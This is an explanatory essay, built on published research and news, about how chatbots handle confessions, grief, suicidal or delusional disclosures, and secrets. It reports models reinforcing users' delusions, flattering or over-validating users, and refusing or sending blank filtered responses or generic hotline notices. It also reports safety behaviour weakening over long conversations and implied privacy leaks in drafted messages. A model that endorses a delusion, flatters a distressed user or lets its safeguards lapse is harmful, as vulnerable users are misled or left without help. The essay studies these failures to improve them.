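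A typical comforting reply would tell her that managing a parent's money is hard, that everyone makes mistakes and that she should be kind to herself. If she only paid a bill late, this is true but won't help much, since she can assume that the chatbot would think worse of her if it knew what she had done. If she took the £6,000, the reply makes it easier to put off dealing with it for another month, and her mother may lose her room. A forum-style verdict ("You betrayed her trust. Own up and put it right.") would be harsh but useful if she took the money, but if she only paid a bill late, it would send her back to her mother to apologise again for £12.

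Which of these replies is right depends on what she did, so the chatbot should first ask, "What happened with the account?" That question suits both versions, but it settles only the chatbot's first reply.

After that, the woman with the late bill needs to hear plainly how serious her mistake was: "It was three weeks late, it cost £12 and you paid it. That's a small mistake." This contradicts her and will probably make her feel better, but it isn't flattery, because the facts support it. The chatbot might then ask about the two months without sleep, since guilt this far out of proportion can be a sign of depression.

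The other woman needs a reply that keeps her mother in view: "That can't have been easy to say. The home's fees are overdue because that money went on your rent, so they need to hear from you this week. How much could you pay back now?" The first sentence validates and nothing in the rest endorses. If she says that she only wanted to tell someone, the chatbot can slow down, but it shouldn't drop the matter of the fees as it could drop the matter of the electricity bill. (Whether it should ever tell anybody else is a question of confidentiality.)

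A general instruction is unlikely to produce both validating and less validating replies. When Cheng and colleagues told models to be less validating "when it is appropriate to do so", the models became less validating in response to either nearly every message or hardly any.

### Too much public verdict or too little

Most of the failures in these studies come from models judging too little. When no one asks them for a label, models don't talk like r/AmItheAsshole. They blame the writer about a quarter as often as when someone does ask, and they excuse people whom the forum condemned. A model that carried the forum's manner into private conversation would be too harsh on the woman with the late bill. That error appears much less often in the evidence, partly because hardly anyone has tested for it.

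The private replies mainly lack someone to speak for the absent person. On a forum, a few onlookers will take the mother's side. A human confidant may do so too, since a friend who advises on a conflict often knows the other people in it and has to live with the results, as Cheng and colleagues observe. A chatbot will never meet the mother. This problem comes more from the privacy of the conversation than from a public style of writing, which is evidence against the mismatch argument. The soothing tone could still come from public self-help writing or from preference training, though the ratings that Cheng and colleagues examined favoured it only slightly. In answers to requests for advice, 38% of the preferred replies were validating, compared with 33% of the rejected ones.

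The tests, on the other hand, focus too much on public verdicts. They score every reply by how it answers the question that forum users ask about a stranger. A good confidant would first have to ask "What happened with the account?", but that reply would earn no credit in the two-sided test, which accepts only YTA or NTA.

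## Grief and bad news: listening before advising

"What happened?" is a good question for someone who has confessed in private, but it would be rude under a public announcement of a death. Funeral.com's *Guide to Online Condolence Etiquette* advises people never to ask for details in public, to save the question for a private message, and not to expect a reply. Following these rules leads to messages like "So sorry for your loss. Thinking of you all." Such a message contains no question, suits any bereaved reader and needs no follow-up. The man who missed his father's death might be glad to get it, but it doesn't address the phone call he ignored.

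### Condolence as a public genre

In *Condolence and Empathy in Online Communities*, Zhou and Jurgens (2020) used a classifier to find 2.8 million condolences on Reddit, with a median length of 21 words. Short condolences mostly expressed sympathy, medium-length ones often added the writer's own experience, and the longest contained a lot of advice.

Zhou and Jurgens then compared 23,301 condolences that drew thanks with about 150,000 that didn't. Advice and stock sympathy were less likely to draw thanks, while comments that reused the distressed person's words were more likely to. This agrees with research on in-person support. But comments whose writers shared the distressed person's view of the situation drew less thanks, and upbeat comments drew more, although forced cheerfulness tends to be unwelcome in person. They suggest that people may go to Reddit for lighter, less personal support.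 They also point out that a more searching comment might get an appreciative reply without any of the phrases they counted as thanks.

People use set phrases in conversation too. Zawrotna (2023), in *Recapitulation of the analysed material*, found that set phrases were a small part of how people announced a death but dominated the rest of the talk about it. A friend at the man's kitchen table might well start with "I'm so sorry", but would still be there to hear his reply.

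### What bereaved people find helpful

Lehman, Ellard and Wortman (1986), in *Social Support for the Bereaved*, asked 94 bereaved people which attempts at support had helped. They most often named contact with someone who had been through something similar and chances to express their feelings as helpful, and advice and encouragement to recover as unhelpful. When the researchers asked 100 other people what they would do or say for a bereaved person, most of the answers described helpful kinds of support.

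Ignorance probably isn't the main reason that bereaved people get unhelpful advice. Dyregrov's *Micro-sociological Analysis of Social Support Following Traumatic Bereavement*, which draws on interviews with 69 parents who had lost a child, reports that the people around them often struggled to express support in a way that helped. A language model may similarly be able to describe good support when asked but offer something else to a grieving user.

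Cacciatore, Thieleman and colleagues (2021), in *What is good grief support?*, surveyed 372 bereaved adults, three-quarters of whom had lost a child. Asked what had felt supportive, 59% of those who answered described emotional support and 13% described practical help such as childcare or food. Nobody mentioned information. One participant wanted people "who don't try to fix you or hurry you". Of those who had pets or other animals, 89% were satisfied with the support they got from them, while only 40% were satisfied with their family's. This may be partly because animals can't give advice.

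Participants did value advice from other bereaved people. A chatbot can repeat what a bereaved parent wrote on a forum, but it can't draw on the experience of losing a child. Online grief groups satisfied 67% of their users, compared with 56% for counsellors and 52% for friends. These groups have many onlookers, so an audience doesn't prevent people from giving good support. However, the researchers recruited through social media and bereavement organisations, which probably brought in many people who like these groups.

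The survey also asked about "social support", a term few people would apply to a leaflet or website. Information features more in *Support needs, support use and perceived helpfulness of support*, a survey of people bereaved during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants said it helped to feel listened to and understood, but also to get legal and financial advice, learn how grief works and hear that their feelings were normal. In *Support needs of Australians bereaved during the COVID-19 pandemic*, people complained of platitudes and pressure to move on, but the most common answer when they were asked what had been unhelpful was "nothing" (27.9%).

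If the grieving man fears that he is a monster, the leaflet reply may therefore help by telling him that guilt is common after a death. But telling him not to feel guilty argues with the feeling instead of accepting it. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) classes such advice as misattuned, along with urging someone to be strong or to lean on others, such as a support group.

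### The listen-first sequence

Another reason to hold back advice applies when the bad news is only hours old. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026) describes a sequence common to psychological first aid and crisis intervention, two approaches to helping people in acute distress. The helper first steadies the person and builds some trust, then explores the situation, and only then gives information or helps to make a plan. Acute stress narrows attention and reduces working memory, the ability to hold new information in mind while using it, so a person in this state can take in very little at once.

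Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot, "The doctor says Mum has Alzheimer's. I'm in the hospital car park and I can't make myself drive home." A steadying reply would be, "That's a lot to take in. You don't have to drive yet. Is anyone with you?" She answers, "Only Mum. She's asleep in the back. She's already forgotten what the doctor said." The chatbot can now explore further by asking, "So you're the only one who knows. What's the worst part right now?"

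Her answer determines which information is worth giving. If she is afraid that her mother will leave the gas on tonight, she needs to know how to make the cooker safe. The stages of Alzheimer's and the list of local carers' groups can come later.

The man's father died in March, so stress is a weaker reason for listening to him before advising. By now he can probably read a page about grief without difficulty. The better reasons are that bereaved people often say they wanted to be heard, and that nobody can advise him well before learning what he did.

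### Four models and seven simulated caregivers

Fonseca and colleagues tested whether models follow this sequence. Their main measure of listening was simple:

talk-to-listen ratio = words written by the chatbot / words written by the person

In the car park, the woman wrote 19 words and then 14, and the chatbot wrote 16 and then 13. The ratio of the chatbot's words to hers is 29/33, or about 0.9, so she wrote slightly more. If both of the chatbot's replies had been 300 words long, the ratio would have been 600/33, or about 18.

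The researchers created seven help-seekers for a language model to play. Each had learned that day that a close relative had dementia, and none had family or friends to turn to. The characters differed in personality, coping style, confidence in coping, resilience and reactance (the tendency to resist being told what to do). Two pairs differed only in gender or only in age.

The first of the four studies checked whether these profiles showed in what the characters wrote. Four models read the conversations without seeing the profiles and estimated each trait. For characters played by GPT-4.1, the estimates correlated at 0.78 with the intended levels, compared with 0.41 when the researchers removed the psychological profile from the character's instructions. GPT-4.1 therefore played all seven characters in the other studies. Each character talked once with each of four advisers, and GPT-5.4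 judged the 28 conversations, again without seeing the profiles.

In the second study, GPT-5.4 estimated the characters' emotions from their first two and last two messages. Stress fell a little with every adviser, and the differences between advisers were small enough to be due to chance. The third study measured how much the advisers supported the characters' sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others. DeepSeek and Claude did best, and Mistral did worst by a wide margin.

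The fourth study looked at what the advisers did. In the table, "Early solutions" is the number of replies in each conversation that offered advice or a plan before exploring the situation. The last column gives a score out of 36 for crisis-intervention skills.

| Adviser | Talk-to-listen ratio | Words per reply | Early solutions | Crisis skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.84 | 313 | 1.00 | 22.9 |
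| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.88 | 354 | 0.71 | 31.1 |
| Mistral Medium | 3.26 | 587 | 4.29 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.79 | 276 | 0.71 | 28.3 |

Fonseca and colleagues found that all four models talked more than they listened. They also conclude that all four tended to offer solutions too soon, but this describes Mistral much better than the others. Mistral offered early solutions in most of its replies, which averaged about five per conversation, while Claude and DeepSeek did so less than once per conversation.

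GPT-5.4 found no case in which an adviser rushed past an emotional disclosure without acknowledging it. This fits the evidence that models readily validate feelings. They expressed sympathy and then went on for another 200 words or more. The lack of follow-up questions in older models was also less uniform here. Claude's replies contained far more questions than reflections of what the person had said, whereas in five of Mistral's seven conversations GPT-5.4 didn't code any reply as a question. (It gave each reply only one code, so it may have missed some.)

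The ratios probably understate how one-sided real conversations are. Dividing each model's average reply length by its ratio suggests that the simulated caregivers wrote roughly 150 to 190 words per message. Few people would type that much in a hospital car park. If a real person wrote 30 words and the model still replied with 300, the ratio would be 10.

The word counts are the most reliable result because they don't depend on a judge. The other results depend on one model's judgments of conversations between other models, about one kind of bad news in a British setting. OpenAI made both the judge and one of the four advisers, although that adviser didn't come first overall. The researchers used the models through a developer service with minimal instructions, so they might behave differently in a consumer app. Newer models have since replaced all four advisers.

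The study also can't show that a high ratio does harm. Mistral wrote about twice as much as DeepSeek and offered early solutions six times as often, but the characters' estimated emotions didn't differ reliably between the two models. With only seven characters, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Claude had the second-highest ratio and the best score for crisis skills.

The models' replies don't look much like copies of public condolences. They were roughly six to twelve times as long as the average condolence on Reddit, which was 48 words (a few very long ones pull the mean well above the median). The replies are closer to the longest condolences, which are full of advice.

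### What bereaved people value in chatbots

There is little research on bereaved people who use ordinary chatbots. For *The "Conversation" about Loss* (2023), Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues interviewed ten mourners, some of whom used the companion app Replika as a friend. One man, who had lost his stepfather, said it answered as "a really supportive friend" would. It asked how he was, said it was sorry to hear he felt lonely and sometimes helped him meditate. Another, who had lost a co-worker, was frustrated because it forgot the topic within two sentences. The researchers argue that mourners don't necessarily need answers or advice, and may just need someone to be there. Replika is designed for companionship, though, and the version these men used was much less capable than current assistants.

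Fear of being judged seems to make people disclose less to a human listener, and it may also affect how much support helps them. Across six studies with 3,341 participants, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people feared judgment less after receiving support from AI than after support from a person, and that this improved their well-being. Being less afraid of judgment might matter more to the grieving man than how well the chatbot listens.

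Other users valued guidance as well as a safe place to talk. In *It happened to be the perfect thing*, Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used generative AI chatbots for their mental health, some of whom described healing from loss. The participants praised the chatbots' advice, particularly about relationships, which is evidence against the idea that advice is what goes wrong. But people who gave up after one bad reply would be unlikely to volunteer for such an interview.

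The largest survey, *Grief in the Age of AI*, comes from Empathy, a company that sells bereavement support. It covers more than 6,000 bereaved adults. Nearly a quarter of the AI users among them had turned to AI while grieving, for practical guidance as well as comfort, and 97% of that group reported a positive impact. Empathy has an interest in that result, and the figure can't show whether shorter replies or more questions would have helped more.

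### When someone wants information

A person who writes to a chatbot may want a lot of information. They may have a friend to cry with and need the chatbot to explain probate. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) cites research in which users moved between venting, reflection, companionship and practical problem-solving. A written reply also puts less strain on memory than a spoken one because the person can reread it later, though in a long reply they would still have to find the part they need right away.

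Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate advice that people asked for from advice they didn't. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) includes replies to bereaved people about psychotherapy, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered one person with a list of options. A list suits a request for options. If the woman asks whether her mother can still live alone, she should get a short, direct answer, perhaps followed by a question about how her mother is managing. That reply could lose marks on a test that penalises every solution offered before exploration.

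Asking questions can also be the wrong way to listen. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reproduces a test conversation with a user who lost a baby during his partner's pregnancy. Claude Opus 4.5 told him that his grief was real, then asked how he and his partner were doing with each other. He replied that the question made him feel he had to talk about how well he was supporting her, when he "just wanted someone to say I lost him too". Claude then told him that he had lost the baby too, and he thanked Claude. He got what he needed by saying plainly what was wrong with the question. The parents in Dyregrov's interviews similarly recommended being frank with the people around them.

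## Crisis: when someone discloses suicidal thoughts or delusions

The man who lost the baby could tell Claude what was wrong with its question, but someone who is thinking about suicide may just close the app after a bad reply. A person with a delusion, a false belief held despite strong evidence against it, may not notice a bad reply if it agrees with them.

### Rules for a readership and rules for one listener

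Newspapers follow special rules on suicide because suicides tend to rise after prominent coverage of one, particularly a celebrity's. Under media guidelines such as the World Health Organization's, journalists should leave out the method, avoid dramatic headlines and say where readers can get help. A journalist can't tell which of their many readers are at risk and will never hear from most of them, so the safest article gives no reader anything to imitate. A helpline number at the end does no harm to readers who don't need it.

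A clinician talking with one patient needs details that an article about suicide should omit. Standard clinical advice is to ask directly whether the person is thinking about suicide and, if so, whether they have a plan and how soon they might act. The answers help the clinician decide what to do immediately.

In a randomised trial published in 2005, Madelyn Gould and colleagues tested whether asking about suicide could plant the idea, as people often worry it will. The trial included 2,342 students at high schools in New York State. One group answered questions about suicide in a first survey, and both groups answered them in a second survey two days later. The students who had already answered them were no more distressed or suicidal than the others, and this was also true of students at high risk. But a school can follow up worrying answers in person, so the trial doesn't show that a chatbot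 can safely ask the same questions.

How an automated system responds to the answer could matter more. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* analysed a randomised trial in which people took a depression test online. Giving them feedback didn't worsen their depression, but the researchers couldn't rule out that feedback not tailored to the person increased suicidal thoughts. The trial wasn't designed to test this, and they call for trials that are.

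*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten clinical guidelines and manuals from the US and UK. Nine stress the relationship between therapist and client, eight warn against enabling suicidal thinking, seven deal with the client's housing, and five deal with sending a client to hospital when necessary. This guidance therefore depends on a listener who stays involved and can act outside the conversation. A chatbot can ask the questions, but it usually can't do either of those things.

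Suppose the man who missed his father's death writes late one night, "Sometimes I think it should have been me." He may mean that he feels guilty, or that he wants to die. A chatbot could reply, "I'm sorry you're feeling this way. If you're having thoughts of suicide, please contact a crisis line," and give the number. This would be a good way to end a newspaper article or a forum comment, but it doesn't find out what he meant. If he only feels guilty, he learns that talking about his father gets him referred to a crisis line. If he wants to die, he has just told someone, and the chatbot sends him elsewhere without asking whether he is alone or will be safe until morning.

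A reply for one listener might be, "When you think that, do you ever think about ending your life?" If he says yes, the chatbot should give him a crisis line number, ask whether he is safe right now, and perhaps offer to help him work out what to say when he calls. If he has already written that he is going to kill himself tonight, the chatbot should give him the number first.

Developers train models to give hotline notices. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes training models to direct people to crisis helplines. This post-training is enough to explain the notices, so they are weak evidence for the mismatch argument, even though public writing about suicide often ends with one and models may have learned from it too.

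### Unsafe replies, compared with therapists'

Moore and colleagues also tested how models respond to symptoms. A psychiatrist on the team helped write ten messages, two each for suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania and obsessive-compulsive behaviour. Each message came with a yes-or-no question for judging the reply. The models received a summary of the clinical guidelines as instructions, which greatly improved their replies.

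GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models gave appropriate replies less than 80% of the time, while 16 human therapists did so 93% of the time. The models did best on mania, where almost every reply was appropriate. About 80% of their replies to suicidal thoughts were appropriate, but for delusions the figure was only about 45% for GPT-4o and the largest Llama model. Five commercial chatbots that people can use for therapy replied appropriately to around half of the messages.

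In one of the suicide tests, the writer mentions a recent loss and then asks a factual question whose answer could be dangerous. In one reply, GPT-4o expressed sympathy, suggested contacting a mental health professional, and then answered the question. That reply would have passed if it had been graded only on whether it included a referral.

In one of the delusion tests, the writer claims to be dead. To pass, a model had to tell the writer that this was untrue. None did. They all asked the writer to say more, which would be good listening in most conversations. The requirement is debatable, because psychiatrists often question a delusion only cautiously for fear of making the person defensive, so some of the failed replies might have been acceptable ways to begin. The reply from Noni, a chatbot on the therapy platform 7 Cups, was not acceptable even as a beginning, because it sympathised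 with the writer's difficult feelings "after passing away".

In a separate experiment, Moore and colleagues measured stigma, or prejudice against people with a mental illness. They gave models descriptions of fictional people and asked questions such as how willing the model would be to work closely with the person described. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%. Models generally showed more stigma towards people with alcohol dependence or schizophrenia than towards people with depression, and none towards people with ordinary troubles. This is weaker evidence than the test messages, because a model that answers a survey badly might still treat a user well.

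The test used only ten messages, and all the models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants. But the therapists' score of 93% shows that the test was fair enough for trained people to pass.

### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

In October 2026, Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported in TIME on new research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but poor at referring people to help. The research appears to be Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, from the data company Scale AI. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each one they also settled a list of things a good reply should do, weighted by importance. Three AI judges then marked 25 models' replies, and a model's score was the share of the weighted list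 that it satisfied:

score = Σ(weights of satisfied criteria) / Σ(all weights)

The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. The clinicians' own replies scored 98.7%, but the clinicians had the list in front of them when they wrote.

The finding in the TIME headline concerns a conditional probability:

gap = P(misses at least one resource criterion | meets every recognition criterion)

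Models fully recognised the crisis in 36,337 of the conversations that the judges scored, but missed at least one resource criterion in 12,824 of those (35.3%). That rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations in the gap and found that models still offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them, and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. If that sample is typical, models offered no route in about 2% of the conversations where they recognised the crisis (5.5% of 35.3%). In most of the other conversations in the gap, the help was incomplete or generic, such as a phone number without the particular service or safety step that the clinicians wanted.

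Models were much weaker at de-escalation, which means bringing down the immediate intensity of a crisis:

| What the clinicians wanted | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Engage with compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give usable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
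| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Several models scored above 85% for compassion and below 50% for de-escalation. They did about as well with people who were acting on suicidal thoughts (71.9%) as with people who were planning to (70.0%), although ideally replies would improve as the danger grows. The disclaimer row matters less than it seems to, because the software that drafted the lists put a disclaimer in every one, and clinicians often disagreed about whether a reply contained one.

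The scoring favored longer replies, which is a problem for anyone who wants models to listen. The top model's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for a typical model, and a simple adjustment for length moved the top model from first place to seventh. A reply could therefore score well for being thorough and still be too long for someone in acute distress to take in.

The judges also marked only the last reply in each conversation. In 21% of the longer conversations in the gap sample, the model had offered a route to help earlier but didn't repeat it. A chatbot that gave the number immediately and then spent its next two replies finding out what had happened could lose marks for not repeating the number.

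Rein and colleagues tested whether models fail because they are unable to do what the clinicians wanted or because they judge replies by a different standard. They showed 22 models their own failed replies, each beside a reply that met the missed criterion. For 85% of the lost marks, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion when given the criterion, but didn't choose that reply as the better message without it. About 39% of the explanations for missed resource criteria argued that leaving the resource out was right. That judgement may be wrong, but the result suggests that developers could change the behaviour with different training, without waiting for more capable models.

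### Validating the distress without endorsing the delusion

Clinicians try to acknowledge how frightening a delusion is without agreeing that it is true, and chatbots should treat this distinction as a safety rule. If a woman tells a chatbot that it has chosen her to carry a message to the world, and that she hasn't slept for three nights, replying "You were chosen for a reason" endorses the delusion. A safer reply is "Three nights without sleep must be frightening. I'm a computer program and I haven't chosen anyone. Who could be with you today?" This validates her fear, briefly denies the belief and turns to her safety.

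Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, tested whether models can do this over several turns. They built 30 fictional users from features of 40 reported cases in which a chatbot had reinforced a delusion. A language model played each user in 16-turn conversations that began casually, moved through mild and moderate distress, and ended with four turns in which the user disclosed thoughts of self-harm, suicide or harming others. Each user had two versions with the same distress, only one of which had a delusion, so differences in how models responded to them should mostly come from the delusion.

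GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of their replies to the delusional users. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. The smaller models were also less likely to point users towards help when the conversation involved a delusion. OLMo 3 7B did so at least once in the last four turns of 66% of conversations without a delusion, but only 22% of those with one. For Qwen3 30B, the share fell from 37% to 11%.

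The models usually detected the distress. When Aquilina and colleagues asked them to rate it before replying, they rated it moderate in at least 88% of those last turns, with or without a delusion. This resembles the gap in *DistressBench*, but it probably has a different cause, because these models had accepted a story in which the danger made sense. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B treated self-harm as a risk when an ordinary distressed user disclosed it, but called it meaningful when the user gave it a spiritual purpose.

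GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, intervened more often when there was a delusion. Claude's replies were more dismissive of feelings than GPT-5.5's (0.71 versus 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2), so a model can refuse to endorse a delusion and still not validate the fear very well. The judges agreed much less about empathy than about safety, so that difference is less certain. These failures are poor evidence for the mismatch argument, because someone writing in public would have good reason not to tell a stranger that self-harm has a spiritual purpose.

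### Why safeguards can weaken in long conversations

A long conversation would be riskier even if a model never got worse. If each reply has a probability *q* of being unsafe, the probability of at least one unsafe reply in *n* replies is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 1%, this probability is about 5% over five replies and 63% over a hundred. Someone who confides in a chatbot every night for a month will easily receive a hundred replies.

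But *q* may also rise. A model computes each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, which soon make up a large part of it. If those replies accepted the user's account, accepting it again will seem the most natural continuation. Aquilina and colleagues call this build-up "narrative debt". In their delusional conversations, longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premises correlated with fewer interventions (−0.44), whereas in the matched conversations without a delusion they correlated with slightly more (+0.26). Runs of emotional validation correlated with fewer interventions to the same degree in both. These correlations can't show that acceptance caused the later failures, but replaying the same conversations with one early reply changed would test it. Lu and colleagues also measured a drift away from the assistant persona, which may add to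 the problem.

Signs of danger can also appear gradually. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by the company Mpathic, in which 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. The leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers but had trouble when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. *Teens Are Turning to AI for Support* reports the same pattern in tests by Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm Lab, where chatbots handled explicit statements well but missed subtler clues. A safeguard that checks each message separately could miss a risk that is clear only when the messages are read together.

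It is hard to measure how much models weaken as conversations get longer. In *DistressBench*, models scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on multi-turn conversations, but the longer conversations may have been harder, and almost all had only three user turns. Rein and colleagues tried to identify where replies went wrong but gave up because clinicians' labels for individual turns agreed barely more than chance. They also published 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make a small Gemini model fail. The testers succeeded in 18, most often by drawing the model into flattery.

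Newer safeguards may hold up better. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said apply safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The following month, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen for their difficulty. In the simulations by Aquilina and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 intervened more as the conversation with a delusional user went on, and by the eighth turn it did so in nearly every reply. But 16 turns is far shorter than the months of daily conversation in some reported cases.

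### *Raine v. OpenAI*

The best-known of those cases is a lawsuit by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. They allege that ChatGPT guided him to take his own life, and are suing OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that, according to the complaint, Adam's conversations with ChatGPT became friendlier and he began to open up about his life, until ChatGPT had taken "the role of confidant and therapist". The complaint also alleges that OpenAI could have stopped dangerous conversations or flagged them for human review, just as it blocks requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to.

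OpenAI denies that it caused his death and has argued in court that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than a hundred times. Even if it did, other replies in the same conversations could have been harmful. On the day the family sued, OpenAI also published a post acknowledging that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, though the admission concerned the product in general rather than his death.

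The courts have so far established very little about what happened. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, grouped *Raine* with eleven other suits against OpenAI so that one judge could handle them all. Adam's father had opposed this. The court found the cases complex, but made no finding about what ChatGPT wrote or whether it caused anyone's death. In August 2026 a judge approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

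### Missed risks and false alarms

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and around 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change significantly as its methods improved. They are now more than a year old, and at a billion weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.5 million people.

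More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with the model update it announced alongside these figures, including by writing ideal replies and rating the models' replies. They found 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. In OpenAI's automated test, 91% of the new model's replies complied with the desired behaviour, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. But the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable, so the 91% figure reflects one company's definition of a good reply.

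Since so few users are at risk, even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms. If 1,500 of a million users are at risk (0.15%), a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 1,425 people who are at risk and 9,985 who are not. Only about one alarm in eight would be correct. OpenAI makes the same point about its own system, and accepts some false positives to miss fewer people.

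This is reasonable if a false alarm does little harm. Let *p* be the probability that a user is at risk, *M* the harm of missing a risk and *F* the harm of a false alarm. Sending a hotline notice is then better than sending nothing when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

A rule for sending crisis notices will send too many if it assumes that a notice always prevents the harm. Under that assumption, if missing a risk is a thousand times worse than a false alarm, a notice would be worth sending whenever the chance that the user is at risk is above about 0.1%. The share of ordinary users at risk is higher than that, so everyone would get notices. People stop reading a notice that they see every day, and someone who gets one after mentioning a sad evening may not mention the next. Asking a direct question avoids much of this. It does little harm if the person is safe, and if they aren't, their answer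 makes the risk much clearer.

Chatbots also still make the other error. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* reports that general-purpose chatbots failed to refer simulated teenagers to suitable help in about a quarter of conversations. An automatic filter can make both errors. One model in *DistressBench* returned no text in 34.2% of conversations where a user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A benchmark that rewards refusal would have counted each empty response as a success.

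Experts don't agree on what a chatbot should do after giving someone a crisis line number. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* found that only two of six models, Claude and Grok 3, consistently invited the person to keep talking. Continuing the conversation may help the person feel supported until they reach a human, but because a chatbot can't keep anyone safe, it may be more responsible for it to stop and firmly repeat that they should contact one. Sentio calls for more research on which approach reduces risk.

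Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American whose death is the subject of NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. If the chatbot had stopped talking to her, she might have had nowhere else to talk about them. But by continuing, it may have made it easier for her not to tell anyone else. In such a case, it would be better for a chatbot to keep talking while helping the user tell someone close to them or their therapist, for instance by drafting a message.

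In 2026 OpenAI added a feature that lets users name someone they trust for ChatGPT to contact. Someone already in crisis may find it difficult to set up, according to *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026). The feature would probably help more people if ChatGPT suggested it in a calmer conversation, weeks before they needed it.

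## Secrets: what a chatbot does with what it is told

A feature that contacts a trusted person may tell them something the user has told only the chatbot. A secret is information that someone shares while expecting the listener to keep it from certain people. The man who missed his father's death could tell six friends his secret and still be keeping it from his mother. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) takes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum the point that people who call something secret usually mean it is secret from someone in particular.

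Forum commenters seldom have to keep secrets, because everyone on the thread has already read the post. A chatbot may have to keep a secret for months, and can reveal it in a message it drafts for somebody else. The company that runs the chatbot can also let other people see the conversation.

### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, holds that information is private when it flows as people in that setting expect. A patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist but not to an advertiser, although the results are equally sensitive. The theory describes each flow by five parameters: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition on which it passes, such as "in confidence" or "with consent").

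Suppose Ruth writes to a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations: "Dan's got multiple sclerosis. Only his sister and I know. How do I help without fussing?" Two weeks later she writes, "Tell the walking group that Dan and I can't make Saturday." If the chatbot mentioned the diagnosis in that message, it would create the flow shown in the last column.

| Parameter | Dan tells Ruth | Ruth tells the chatbot | The message tells the group |
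|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Dan | Dan | Dan |
| Sender | Dan | Ruth | Ruth, using the chatbot's draft |
| Recipient | Ruth | The chatbot and its provider | Eleven walkers |
| Type | Diagnosis | Diagnosis | Diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | To get advice on helping him | None that Dan has agreed to |

A good draft would be "Dan and I can't make Saturday. Have a good walk!" The draft "Dan's health isn't great at the moment, so we'll miss Saturday" doesn't name the illness, but eleven people would start guessing. *InferPriv* (2026), a test of what a recipient can work out from indirect cues in a model's reply, found that models gave away substantially more through such cues than by stating private information outright. Telling the models to protect privacy reduced both kinds of leak but didn't eliminate the indirect kind.

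Leaving Dan out of the message would also be a mistake, because the group might wait for him at the station. If Ruth were writing to Dan's sister, the draft could mention the diagnosis. If the walk involved a steep ridge and Ruth wanted to warn the leader about Dan's balance, the chatbot should ask whether Dan is happy for the leader to know.

A group message is harder to get right than a message to one person because it has to suit every recipient. With *N* recipients and *K* private facts, there are *N* × *K* pairs of recipient and fact to check, and one unsuitable pair is enough for a leak. Dan's diagnosis alone creates eleven pairs, one for each recipient in the group.

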